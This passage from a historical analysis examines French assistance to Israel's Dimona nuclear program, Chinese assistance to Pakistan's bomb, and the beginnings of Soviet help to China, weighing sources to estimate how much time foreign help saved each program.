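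Israel had no working reactor in 1958. Kroenig credits it with a small research reactor that year, but an American company had only started building that reactor, at Soreq, in January, and it first ran in June 1960. The one-megawatt reactor was built under the American "Atoms for Peace" program, and Cohen and Burr think it served the weapons project mainly as camouflage.

In July 1956, Bergmann had asked Washington for a larger, ten-megawatt reactor and ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. American officials replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter inspection, and Israel dropped the request. Bergmann preferred that Israel rely on itself, but Peres thought it could not reinvent everything and needed a foreign supplier for the whole package.

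### The agreements of 1956 and 1957

In September 1956, Peres and Bergmann asked the French commission for help towards something like a nuclear "capacity", according to Goldschmidt, who was present but could not recall the exact word. He understood that they vaguely hoped to be able to make a bomb in ten or fifteen years. The two commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. French leaders approved it in October at Sèvres, at the end of the secret conference where France, Britain and Israel planned their attack on Egypt. This first deal did not include a reprocessing plant.

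After the Suez war, Peres asked for much more, and over the next year he obtained a plant to reprocess fuel and a reactor comparable to the G-1 at Marcoule, where France made its own plutonium. In Cohen's *Interview with André Finkelstein* (1993), Finkelstein, who worked with Goldschmidt, blamed the year of negotiation mostly on French officials' indecision.

The deal nearly failed inside the French commission because of the reprocessing plant. Francis Perrin, the high commissioner, was happy to help Israel start in atomic energy but objected to a plutonium factory. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commission with him, wanted Perrin's signature. Goldschmidt went back and forth between their offices for days or weeks, until he caught Perrin getting into his car and made him decide. Perrin signed, but always claimed afterwards that Goldschmidt had extorted the signature.

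According to the Center for Israel Education, Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury gave the last political approval for the reactor and the reprocessing plant in a letter he signed on 1 October 1957, as he lost office, and dated 30 September so that it would be valid. Cohen and Burr date the main agreement to 3 October in one passage and 30 October in another. On either date, the agreement came almost ten years before Israel's first device. Kroenig dates French help from 1959, which makes the interval look closer to eight years.

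Israel paid heavily for French help. Finkelstein recalled that Guy Mollet, prime minister during the Suez war, wanted a very high price for the reactor, and that Israel also had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. The French commission took a large cash bonus for its know-how. If French help sped up the program, low cost was therefore not the reason.

### Building the site

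Construction started in early 1958. The French engineering firm that had worked on Marcoule feared an Arab boycott, so it recruited subcontractors for the reactor under another company name and a false address. In December 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told President Eisenhower's National Security Council that French assistance included equipment, personnel, training and fuel. About 25 French technicians still worked at Dimona in 1965, and their number fell until the end of that year. Their presence reassured the American inspectors, who thought a secret diversion was less likely with people on site who knew every building.

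Israel told Washington that the reactor's power was 24 megawatts. In August 1957, a Norwegian official had described it as a 40-megawatt "production reactor". Finkelstein agreed with Cohen that Israel had asked for a reactor it could later run at higher power.

That official, Gunnar Randers, was arranging Israel's supply of heavy water. Norsk Hydro was the only company outside the United States with any to sell, and in early 1956 Norway had told Israel that it could deliver none before the end of 1960. But Britain had a surplus that it had bought from Norway. In February 1959 the Norwegian company Noratom agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of this surplus, which went directly from Britain to Israel. Norway's foreign ministry insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right of inspection, and Israel accepted both.

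The reprocessing plant was the most secret part of the site. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, describe a French-designed facility six stories deep that very few people in either country knew about. When Goldschmidt visited Dimona in 1963, his hosts did not show it to him. The contractor, Saint-Gobain, had already built the French commission's own plutonium plant at Marcoule, so Israel was buying a copy of a working plant from the company that built the original.

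### De Gaulle's order and what came after

Charles de Gaulle took power in France in mid-1958 but did not stop the project until 1960. Goldschmidt guessed that the strongly pro-Israeli minister for atomic energy, Jacques Soustelle, had kept the matter to himself. In 1960 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told de Gaulle that France must stop work on the plutonium plant. De Gaulle agreed to finish only the reactor. Goldschmidt believed that deliveries of equipment ended then, and he said he did not know how the Israelis continued.

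According to Finkelstein, the head of the French company at the site told him that Paris had ordered the company to dismiss its staff, and that the Israelis set up another company the same day and rehired them. This account is second-hand and was given more than thirty years later, but other accounts also say the work continued. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the plant was covered by a separate contract between Israel and Saint-Gobain, which the company kept honoring after 1960. According to a Jerusalem Post report on a biography of Peres, the cooperation agreements ended in 1961, but France still helped Israel finish Dimona. Finkelstein doubted that Saint-Gobain could have built the plant without government approval in the first place, and thought that de Gaulle probably knew the work was continuing.

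Builders finished the plant around 1965, after some delays, and it was the last part of Dimona to be completed. In December 1960 American intelligence agencies had expected Israel to have some weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 or 1964, and possibly by 1962. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel began producing it in 1966. The agencies may have underestimated how long the work would take, but de Gaulle's order affected the slowest part of the project, so France's change of policy probably explains some of the gap.

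France also tried to control the fuel. Couve de Murville told the Americans that France would supply the raw material and take back any plutonium, and Goldschmidt recalled that part of the uranium was only on loan. Around 1964 the French learned that Israel was secretly trying to buy uranium elsewhere, and they ended all uranium dealings with it. By then the requirement to return the plutonium had little force. Israel never sent back the used fuel because it had its own reprocessing plant.

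In late May or early June 1967, as war with Egypt approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. It had a plan to set one off as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. The assembly became public only in 2017, when a senior participant's testimony was published posthumously.

### How many years France saved

The judgments in this table are inferences from the dates, not findings by historians.

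| Help | On the critical path? | Without it, Israel would have had to |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Yes | Design its own, or accept inspection as the price of someone else's |
| Reprocessing plant | Yes, as the last part finished | Design and build one with no experience |
| French engineers and training | Yes, since they built both | Train its own staff first and learn from mistakes |
| Heavy water | Probably not | Wait for Norway's later delivery date, or make its own |
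| Uranium | Probably not for long | Buy it elsewhere, as it tried to do |

The heavy water shows why essential aid may save no time. The reactor could not run without it, but in December 1960 Israel's ambassador told the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that the reactor was still three or four years from completion. Water delivered in 1961 would therefore have been soon enough. Losing the Norwegian source entirely could have caused a long delay, since Goldschmidt estimated that France's own program would have been set back three years without heavy water from Norway.

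Cohen and Burr do not estimate how many years French help saved Israel. Three timetables allow a rough guess, though none of them is good.

- In April 1958 Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an experimental reactor within two and a half years and a large one five to seven years later. Allowing about two years from a finished site to a device, as at Dimona, Israel would have had a bomb between 1967 and 1970. Bergmann was keeping Dimona secret at the time, and he may have had foreign suppliers in mind.
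- Countries that succeeded at reprocessing took ten years on average in the American laboratory survey that Sagan cites. Counting from 1958 and adding the same two years gives 1970.
- France took fifteen years from founding its atomic commission in 1945 to its first test in 1960. Fifteen years from Ben-Gurion's decision of 1955 also gives 1970.

On these figures, France saved Israel about three years. That is probably an underestimate, and a saving of ten years would not be surprising. All three timetables assume that a country with a tiny economy would have done about as well as much larger ones, and the laboratory survey's average leaves out the countries that failed.

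American inspectors in the mid-1960s thought Israel could add a reprocessing plant within 12 to 18 months. If they were right, the French plant saved Israel almost no time. But by then Israeli engineers had worked beside French ones for years, so the estimate is weak evidence of what they could have done alone in 1958.

According to the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'*, Israeli scientists and officials argued from 1955 to 1957 over whether a weapon was feasible or even desirable, and Ben-Gurion gave the go-ahead after Peres had secured massive French assistance. If the French help settled that argument, it made the program possible as well as speeding it up.

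Israel's history shows that a patron can supply nearly the whole critical path, and that a program can survive the patron's withdrawal if it keeps the design and the contractor. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Taiwan and Egypt also had French help with reprocessing, and neither built a weapon. It is hard to tell from this case alone whether Israel succeeded because of the French plant or because of unusual determination and good engineers.

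### Did France share a weapon design?

Perrin is the best-placed witness for the claim that France also helped with the bomb itself. In 1986 Britain's *Sunday Times* quoted him as saying that France had thought it could give Israel the secrets as long as Israel kept them to itself. *France Reportedly Gave Nuclear Data to Israel* (1986), a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, adds that he said the two countries had cooperated in developing weapons. The biography of Peres describes a secret agreement on weapons research made before France formally decided to build its own bomb. American officials had heard similar claims by November 1960, when Herter told the British ambassador of unconfirmed reports that France might be giving Israel the know-how for "crude atomic bombs".

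Goldschmidt disagreed. He told Cohen that France could not have been helping Israel make a bomb in 1956 because it did not yet know how to make one. He believed that any contacts between the two militaries ended when de Gaulle came to power or soon after, and would have been impossible later, but he admitted that he had no proof. He was puzzled about where a country that had never tested got its design. He wondered about a deal with the Americans, though he called the letter he imagined "pure invention".

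There is weaker evidence for the persistent story that Israeli scientists attended the first French test, in the Sahara in February 1960. Finkelstein did not believe it, though he was not sure. He did recall Israelis working on conventional explosives at a military institute in eastern France, alongside Germans who had built rockets during the war. Both men also rejected the idea that Israel had given France useful nuclear know-how in return.

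Cohen, in his questions, called the Sahara stories rumors. In their 2025 account, he and Burr credit France with the design of the reprocessing plant. They do not mention a weapon design, but this does not mean they reject the claim that France supplied one. If Goldschmidt's dates are right, military contact ended before France had any test results to share. However, Perrin stayed in office until 1970 and could have known of later exchanges that Goldschmidt did not. France plausibly shared some weapons knowledge, but there is no good evidence that it handed over a tested design.

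Any French help with weapon design may have done less to speed up the program than it seems. Israel had no plutonium until 1966, so its designers had about eight years from the start of construction at Dimona to prepare a design. France took six years to go from starting its program to testing a device. Design help would have brought the first Israeli weapon forward only if the Israelis, working alone, would not have had a design ready when the plutonium arrived.

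### Cover stories and inspections

The American embassy in Tel Aviv first heard of the reactor in late July 1960, two and a half years after construction began. An employee of the American company that built the Soreq reactor had learned from an Israeli oil executive that Frenchmen were building a power reactor near Beersheba. In September the American ambassador flew over the area in a helicopter, and someone on board asked about a large construction site. Addy Cohen, the Israeli treasury official escorting them, said it was a textile plant. He told Avner Cohen and Burr in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot. Other Israeli officials described a meteorological station and a center for metallurgical research.

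France also made a misleading statement about Dimona. In November 1960 an official of the French atomic commission flatly denied to an American representative that the commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was technically true, because the reactor was not designed to generate power.

American intelligence nevertheless worked out most of the site's purpose within weeks. On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, an American government body, wrote that the project near Beersheba included a "plutonium separation plant", another name for a reprocessing plant. The government declassified this report only recently. In *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) call it the only known American intelligence report to state outright that Dimona would have such a plant. The formal estimate of 8 December more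 cautiously called plutonium for weapons "at least one major purpose" of the site.

Later estimates, from 1961 to at least 1967, assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build a reprocessing plant. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why the earlier knowledge of the plant disappeared, unless only a few people had access to it.

Between 1961 and 1969 the United States sent eight teams of inspectors to Dimona, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel in 1963 to accept regular visits. Before each visit the Dimona staff spent weeks hiding the underground plant and disguising other parts of the site. The 1965 team saw no near-term possibility of a weapons program. In 1966 the inspectors said there was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant.

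A far more accurate warning came in February 1967, when several Israeli sources told the American embassy that the reprocessing plant was complete or nearly so and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, urged caution. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability* quotes his impression that Dimona was "not running at full blast". An inspection team visited the site in April, and its *Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) gives the members' unanimous view that there was no discernible evidence that Israel intended to make material for weapons. Israel assembled its first devices about a month after the visit.

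### Could earlier discovery have ended the project?

Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had discovered Dimona two years earlier, or perhaps even one, the project might not have survived, because early American pressure on France and Norway could have ended it. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* makes the same argument and adds that the late 1950s may have been the only time when Israel would have traded the project for an American security guarantee. Goldschmidt's memory of the 1956 meeting gives that idea some support. He recalled the Israelis telling the French that once Israel was on the way to nuclear independence, Washington would probably offer the guarantee it had always refused.

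American pressure on France would have had the best chance of stopping Israel's weapons program in late 1958. Dimona was then little more than an excavation, Norway had not yet agreed to sell the heavy water, and France's new leader, Charles de Gaulle, had no stake in the deal. He opposed the reprocessing plant in 1960, apparently before American diplomats knew that Dimona existed. Had Washington raised the matter two years earlier, he could have stopped work on the plant before Saint-Gobain delivered much of it. Insisting on inspectors might have been enough, without canceling the reactor, because Israel had already abandoned its request to the United States rather than accept strict inspection.

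The case that early discovery would have made a difference is weaker for late 1959, because by then Israel had its heavy water agreement and had been building for nearly two years. The larger doubt is whether Washington would have acted at all. An American post-mortem in January 1961 concluded that officials had enough information to understand Israel's intentions at least a year sooner. In June 1959 the Norwegian foreign ministry had told an American atomic energy official about the heavy water sale, but the memorandum about it never went above mid-level officials. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that Eisenhower saw aerial pictures of the excavation in 1958 and did not react. Cohen and Burr want government records before they rely on such recollections, but if Brugioni was right, Washington discovered the site early and this had no effect on the project.

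When Washington found out about Dimona, it asked questions and encouraged inspection. It considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, which explains some of this restraint. Kennedy had more time and pushed much harder, but the inspections he obtained were of the wrong buildings. By then France had already delivered or contracted to supply most of what it had to give, and pressure on Israel alone could not reverse that. If Washington had discovered the project earlier, it would have had a real chance to stop it by pressing France, but only if Eisenhower had been willing to confront an ally in 1958 over what was then just an excavation.

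## Chinese help to Pakistan

Pakistan's bomb had more foreign sources than Israel's. France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and then backed out. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and went home to run an enrichment laboratory. China supplied a weapon design, uranium and technical advice. An estimate of how many years Chinese help saved Pakistan has to exclude any time Pakistan had already gained from Khan's theft.

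### The French contract and the Dutch centrifuges

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after his country lost a war with India. The following year he began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, which could have handled the used fuel of a power reactor in Karachi. The United States opposed the sale and cut off aid to Pakistan in September 1977. The deal collapsed in 1978, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2010). French officials had proposed changing the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. Mohammed Zia-ul-Haq, the general who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused, and the French concluded that he wanted the bomb. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing decided to cancel the sale, and Pakistan announced the cancellation in August.

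Kroenig dates sensitive French help to Pakistan from 1974. France had transferred mostly blueprints, however, and Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium, not plutonium. The French contract therefore probably did not bring the first weapon any closer, although it may have helped to hide it. American analysts expected Pakistan to take the plutonium route and paid little attention to enrichment until 1978. In April 1978 the CIA judged that the odds of any Pakistani explosive program would "sharply diminish" if the French sale fell through, although Khan's agents were already buying parts for a centrifuge plant.

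Khan had worked for a Dutch manufacturer of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he offered his services to Bhutto and took plans belonging to the enrichment company Urenco. Dutch officials suspected him of spying in 1975 but did not stop him. He then organized a network that bought equipment openly sold for other industrial uses. British customs officials noticed the pattern in 1978, but Pakistan had already obtained a type of electrical equipment that the centrifuges needed, and its engineers soon learned to copy it.

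By January 1979 American intelligence believed that Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs, plans and expertise critical to running an enrichment plant. But the stolen plans lacked a Dutch solution to a vibration problem that made centrifuges crash, and Khan's engineers had to solve it themselves. Still, State Department analysts wrote in 1983 that Pakistan's new laboratories were based on European technology, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

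### Reported transfers from China

The fullest account of Chinese help is a November 2009 Washington Post article by R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). It relies heavily on documents that Khan wrote. According to Khan, Mao Zedong and Bhutto set the terms of a nuclear exchange in mid-1976, and he and two other Pakistani officials worked out the details later that year, when they were in Beijing for Mao's funeral.

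China's most unusual transfer to Pakistan was highly enriched uranium. Zia feared that Israel or India would bomb Pakistan's nuclear sites, and in mid-1982 he sent Khan and a general to Beijing to ask to borrow enough for a few weapons. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, approved. A Pakistani military plane collected 50 kilograms, said to be enough for two weapons, from Urumqi in western China. Sources disagree on the year. Khan gives 1982, while Kroenig dates China's sensitive help from 1981. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given highly enriched uranium for military use to a state without nuclear weapons.

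The table sets Khan's claims beside the evidence that does not depend on his word.

| Transfer | Date | Khan's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Late 1970s to 1982 | Drawings of a simple weapon that China had already tested | CIA intelligence, and lecture notes that turned up in Libya |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | By 1982 | 15 tons, a third of it already slightly enriched | American conclusion in 1983 that China had helped with fissile material |
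| Highly enriched uranium | 1981 or 1982 | 50 kilograms, first as a loan | Statements by former American officials |
| Technicians | From 1976 | Visits lasting weeks, in both directions | Reports of Chinese scientists at Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1984 |
| Help with a plutonium reactor and a reprocessing plant | Not known | Help to a rival Pakistani organization | American worries in 1977 about Chinese help with the Karachi reactor |
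| Ring magnets, a part for centrifuges | 1995 | None | American accusations and a Chinese pledge in 1996 |

A Chinese company sold the magnets after Pakistan already had a bomb, so they could only have helped it enrich more uranium. The National Security Archive (2004) suggests that the Chinese government may not have controlled the sale, because the country's economy had by then grown too complex for it to oversee every export. If so, the sale was an ordinary failure of export control rather than state assistance.

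### Khan as a witness

Khan had strong reasons to tell the story his way. In *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, dated 10 December 2003, he told her to "take a tough stand" if the government moved against him. He expected it to make him a scapegoat for Pakistan's dealings with Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he asked her to give the details to Simon Henderson, a British journalist. Pakistani authorities detained him the following month. He then wrote an 11-page narrative for Pakistani intelligence officers and a five-page summary of the dealings with China. Henderson described the letter in the *Sunday Times* in September 2009 and gave the documents to the Washington Post, which confirmed that they were authentic and corroborated much of their content through interviews in Pakistan and elsewhere. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Post's report "baseless", according to Democracy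 Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009).

Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had sold nuclear secrets on his own. Khan wanted to show that generals and prime ministers had known and approved, so his claims about who authorized what deserve suspicion. He had less reason to exaggerate how much China gave. He was also vain, and boasted that a country unable to make bicycle chains or sewing needles had mastered the most advanced nuclear technology in the shortest possible time. Chinese help takes away some of that credit, so he is fairly believable when he admits that his colleagues had trouble making their own uranium hexafluoride and that Chinese gas let his laboratory start producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982.

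Khan's vanity makes another of his claims harder to trust. He says that Pakistan kept the Chinese uranium in storage until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs with its own uranium. He says he then asked whether China wanted the material back, and China replied that Pakistan could keep it as a gift. If this is true, Khan's laboratory deserves all the credit for Pakistan's first weapons. Smith and Warrick attribute the claim only to Khan, and how much time the Chinese uranium saved depends on whether it is true. An analyst at Arms Control Wonk (2011), a nuclear policy blog, noticed the same pattern in another document that Khan passed to Henderson, which supported Khan's charges against the military and also praised his work.

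### Chinese denials and American conclusions

For two decades, American officials asked about Chinese help and mostly received denials or evasions. In August 1978 the Chinese ambassador in Pakistan said that China would not supply a reprocessing plant in place of the French one, and the State Department found this credible. In September 1979 Charles Van Doren of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping Pakistan's weapons program. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in January 1980 Deng told the American defense secretary that China opposed the program and advised him not to mention the nuclear issue to Pakistan. If Khan is right, the two countries had been exchanging nuclear technology for more than three years by then.

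In the late 1970s the CIA obtained information suggesting, and later confirming, that China had given Pakistan weapon design information, according to Strategic Study India's *Will Communist China Give Nuclear Aid* (2016), a repost of a National Security Archive text. Van Doren either did not know of this or did not believe it.

In December 1982 the American ambassador in Beijing reported that Chinese officials would not give an "unequivocal answer" that they were not helping Pakistan make a nuclear explosive. Six months later a State Department paper concluded that China had helped with the production of fissile material and possibly with the design of a device. This conclusion is more credible because it was inconvenient for American officials, who needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance, and for American companies that hoped to sell reactors to China. The paper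 is vaguer than Khan's account. Its public version does not mention a gift of highly enriched uranium, and the State Department was less sure that China had helped with the weapon design than with the fissile material.

Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. China and the United States initialed a nuclear trade agreement that April. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, Chinese scientists were still working at Kahuta, Pakistan's secret enrichment plant, after the agreement. China repeated its denials in 1989 and 1991, but American officials were still expressing concern in briefing papers in late 1992. In May 1996 China publicly pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection. The Clinton administration told Congress in 1997 that it had no direct evidence of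 transfers to such facilities since the pledge. However, American communications intercepts published by a journalist suggested that a Chinese company was still negotiating with Pakistan months after the pledge.

China's denials are weak evidence, because it would have denied helping Pakistan either way. It wanted American reactors, and American law barred nuclear exports to a country that helped others get the bomb. Fred McGoldrick, a State Department nonproliferation official at the time, told the Post that the United States learned of both the design and the uranium transfers in the 1980s. "We did confront them, and they denied it," he said. Other officials said that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan had traces characteristic of China's bomb program. The traces are evidence that Pakistan received Chinese material, but they don't show when it did or how it used the material.

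The design transfer has the best support because there is physical evidence of it. After Libya gave up its weapons program, which had bought designs from Pakistan, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the papers. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* describes dated, handwritten English notes from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts, apparently given in China in the early 1980s. The note-takers seem to have worked for Khan, since they made fun of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, his rival in the weapons program. Pakistan therefore received teaching as well as drawings, and if the lecturers answered questions, they would have passed on some of the tacit knowledge that drawings leave out.

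### What Pakistan gave in return

Khan briefed three senior Chinese weapons officials at Mao's funeral on how European-designed centrifuges could speed up China's lagging enrichment program. He says Chinese experts then came regularly to Pakistan to learn the technology and stayed in a guesthouse built for them at his research center. Pakistani engineers helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. According to Khan's letter, Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of machines, valves and instruments for it, and its teams stayed in China for weeks at a time.

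Khan's account contradicts Kroenig's, in which China brought enrichment technology to Pakistan. In Khan's version, Pakistan taught China about centrifuges, and China supplied the gas and the weapons knowledge. Both accounts could be partly true, because Chinese engineers could have helped with the chemistry and the running of the plant while learning about the machines. But a Chinese scientist at Kahuta in 1984 may have been there to learn rather than to help. Khan's vanity is a reason to doubt his version, though China's gift of the uranium "in gratitude" is easier to explain if Pakistan had done China a real service.

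The exchange makes it harder to separate China's contribution from that of the Dutch theft. Pakistan had Khan's stolen centrifuge designs to trade, and without them China would have had less reason to be generous, although both countries regarded India as an enemy and might have cooperated anyway. The engineers and equipment that Pakistan sent to Hanzhong were also unavailable at Kahuta, so China's help saved it less time than the gifts alone would have.

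### The American forecasts

Published dates for Pakistan's first usable weapon run from 1985 to 1990. Khan claims Pakistan had a few bombs by 1985, Jo and Gartzke use 1987, and Kroenig uses 1990, the year President George H. W. Bush's administration stopped certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since a government may have the parts of a bomb for years before it assembles one that an aircraft can carry. This five-year range is probably longer than the time Chinese help saved Pakistan, so any estimate of that saving is uncertain.

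American intelligence forecasts give a rough idea of what Pakistan might have done with less help. The earliest is in the U.S. Department of State's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), and the others are in the collections of the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center.

| Date of forecast | What the analysts expected |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Plutonium for a device by 1977 if foreign help with nuclear facilities continued, and a test shortly after with foreign help on the device, or several years later without it |
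| August 1974 | No weapon before 1980, and only with extensive foreign help |
| December 1975 | A plutonium weapon as early as 1978, if Pakistan had a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | Even a very crude device "probably many years away" |
| January 1979 | A plutonium device by 1982, and a test with enriched uranium by 1983 or, more likely, 1984 |
| June 1981 | A workable device probably possible already, but too little fissile material for a test until 1983 |

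The January 1979 forecast is the most useful because the forecasters knew about the centrifuges. It is unclear whether they allowed for Chinese help. The CIA was picking up signs of design help at about that time, but Van Doren was still dismissing the idea eight months later. If the forecasters assumed no help, 1984 was their estimate of when Pakistan would have succeeded with the stolen technology alone. Khan's own date for the first bombs, which were made with all of China's help, is no earlier than 1984.

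The best argument that Pakistan would have finished at about the same time without China combines that forecast with Khan's story that the Chinese uranium stayed in storage. Pakistan made its own fissile material, usually the slowest part of the work, in a plant it designed from Dutch plans and equipped from European suppliers. The American view in June 1981 that Pakistan could probably already build a device suggests that it was waiting for material rather than a design.

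The strongest evidence that Chinese help did speed up the program is the supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Khan had every reason to play down foreign help, yet he says that his colleagues were struggling to make the gas and that Chinese supplies let production begin in 1982. A shortage of gas would have delayed the whole project, however good the centrifuges were. According to Khan's letter, China also helped the atomic energy commission set up a plant to make the gas, so the benefit continued after the first 15 tons. The American forecasters may have assumed that Pakistan could make its own gas. They also expected a plutonium device by 1982, and there is no sign that Pakistan built one.

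The argument about the gas is more convincing than the forecasts because it is based on a particular task that was holding up the program. The forecasts were guesses about a program that American analysts had failed to notice a year earlier. Still, Pakistan would probably have solved the gas problem eventually, as it solved the vibration problem and learned to copy foreign equipment. One to three years saved on the first weapon is a reasonable guess. Ten years would be possible only if Pakistan had no other way of getting the gas, and nothing in Khan's account supports that.

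The survey that Sagan cites also fits the view that Chinese help saved Pakistan a modest amount of time. Pakistan was making bomb-grade uranium eight years after Khan offered his services in 1974, compared with an average of fourteen years for the survey's successful centrifuge programs. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs could alone explain much of the difference.

### Uranium as insurance

The 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could have been China's most valuable help. In mid-1982 Pakistan had only just begun to make its own, and the loan could have given it two weapons well before its own plant produced enough. If Khan's claim that the uranium was kept in storage is false, and Pakistan turned it into weapons at once, the loan may have brought the first weapon forward by two or three years more than the gas did.

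By Khan's account, Zia asked for the uranium because he feared an attack, which was a reason to build weapons immediately, yet nobody touched it for about three years. Pakistan may have been unwilling to use material that it might have to return. It may also have been unable to build a weapon yet. If so, the American analysts of 1981 overestimated its ability, and the delay came from building the weapon itself, not from a lack of fissile material. The Chinese design would then have helped Pakistan more than the unused uranium suggests.

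An air raid would probably have missed the stored uranium, so having it made Pakistan's program less likely to fail, even if it did not make the program faster. If India or Israel had destroyed Kahuta in 1983, Pakistan would still have had material for two bombs. India's prime minister had said in 1979 that he would act at once to "smash" a Pakistani bomb if he learned that Pakistan was ready to test one, and American officials knew that Israel was apparently considering military action. Khan says that after 1985 his laboratory quickly turned the uranium into parts for two more weapons, which enlarged the arsenal but did not produce it any sooner.

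### The value of a tested design

The sources disagree on when China transferred the design, which makes it harder to tell whether the transfer saved time. Khan says the blueprint came with the uranium in mid-1982. The CIA's information dates from the late 1970s and the lecture notes from the early 1980s. Khan's date is probably too late for at least part of the transfer. In the spring of 1982 Pakistani agents were already trying to have metal parts for weapons made abroad, and in July the American envoy Vernon Walters told Zia that the agents had given their suppliers designs for the parts. Pakistan therefore had some design before the flight from Urumqi, either its own or an earlier Chinese one.

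If the Chinese design arrived in the late 1970s, the American judgment of June 1981 is not evidence of what Pakistan could have done alone, because the device that analysts thought it could build may have been a Chinese design. In 1974 the State Department estimated that a lack of foreign bomb technology would delay Pakistan by several years, counted from when it had its plutonium. Pakistan did not have enough fissile material until 1983 at the earliest, more than ten years after Bhutto's decision. France's whole program had taken six years. Pakistan was much poorer than France and had fewer experts, but it had more than ten years to prepare a design, so the Chinese drawings probably brought its first bomb forward by a year or two at most.

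The larger effect of the Chinese design and experts was probably on Pakistan's confidence in its weapon. A state that designs its own first weapon cannot be sure that it works until it explodes one. The Carter and Reagan administrations needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and overlooked its enrichment program as long as it did not test. If Pakistan had tested, Zia would have lost American aid and perhaps provoked India. Pakistan could rely on an untested weapon because China had already exploded the design and Chinese experts could explain it. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, just after India did.

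Pakistan could not be as confident in a copy as in the original, because its engineers had to make the parts themselves. It is also unclear how closely Pakistan's first weapons followed the Chinese design, since two rival organizations were working on the bomb and the lecture notes came from only one of them. But Pakistan had nuclear weapons for about a decade without a full test, which would have been much riskier with a design of its own.

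## Soviet help to China, and why patrons give and withdraw help

Twenty years before it became Pakistan's patron, China received nuclear help itself. The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to help China build an atomic bomb, but by the end of August 1960 it had recalled all its nuclear specialists. China tested its first device on 16 October 1964. Because the specialists left partway through the work, the four years between their departure and the test give some idea of how much Soviet help had contributed. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants to reconstruct what Moscow promised and what it delivered.

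### From a research reactor to a bomb program

Stalin had offered to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but not to share the secrets of making them. When Mao Zedong asked Nikita Khrushchev for help with a nuclear program in October 1954, Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy and offered a small research reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, sharing the technology could have eroded the Soviet Union's military superiority over its allies.

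The help that followed was officially peaceful. The two countries agreed in 1955 to prospect for uranium together and to build the reactor near Beijing. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where several leading Chinese physicists worked. Mao meant to use this help to build a bomb, and his party's leaders had approved a secret weapons program in January 1955. In May 1957 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived at China's main nuclear research institute with about a dozen specialists. The institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left in late 1959, although the second figure presumably includes technicians.

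Khrushchev agreed to help China with weapons only when he needed Mao's support. In June 1957 he survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. In July Moscow told Beijing it was willing to help with the new weapons. A year earlier, when China asked for help with missiles, Moscow had offered little more than teaching materials and university places for 50 students.

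In the agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride to start the enrichment plant. A second agreement, in September 1958, set 1959 or 1960 as the date for finishing the projects.

### What arrived and what Moscow kept back

The table follows Shen and Xia, except for the plutonium plants, where the evidence comes from Kroenig's list of transfers and from *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026), which compares North Korea's program with nine others.

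| Help | What China received |
|---|---|
| Enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Equipment, and Soviet engineers to install it until July 1960 |
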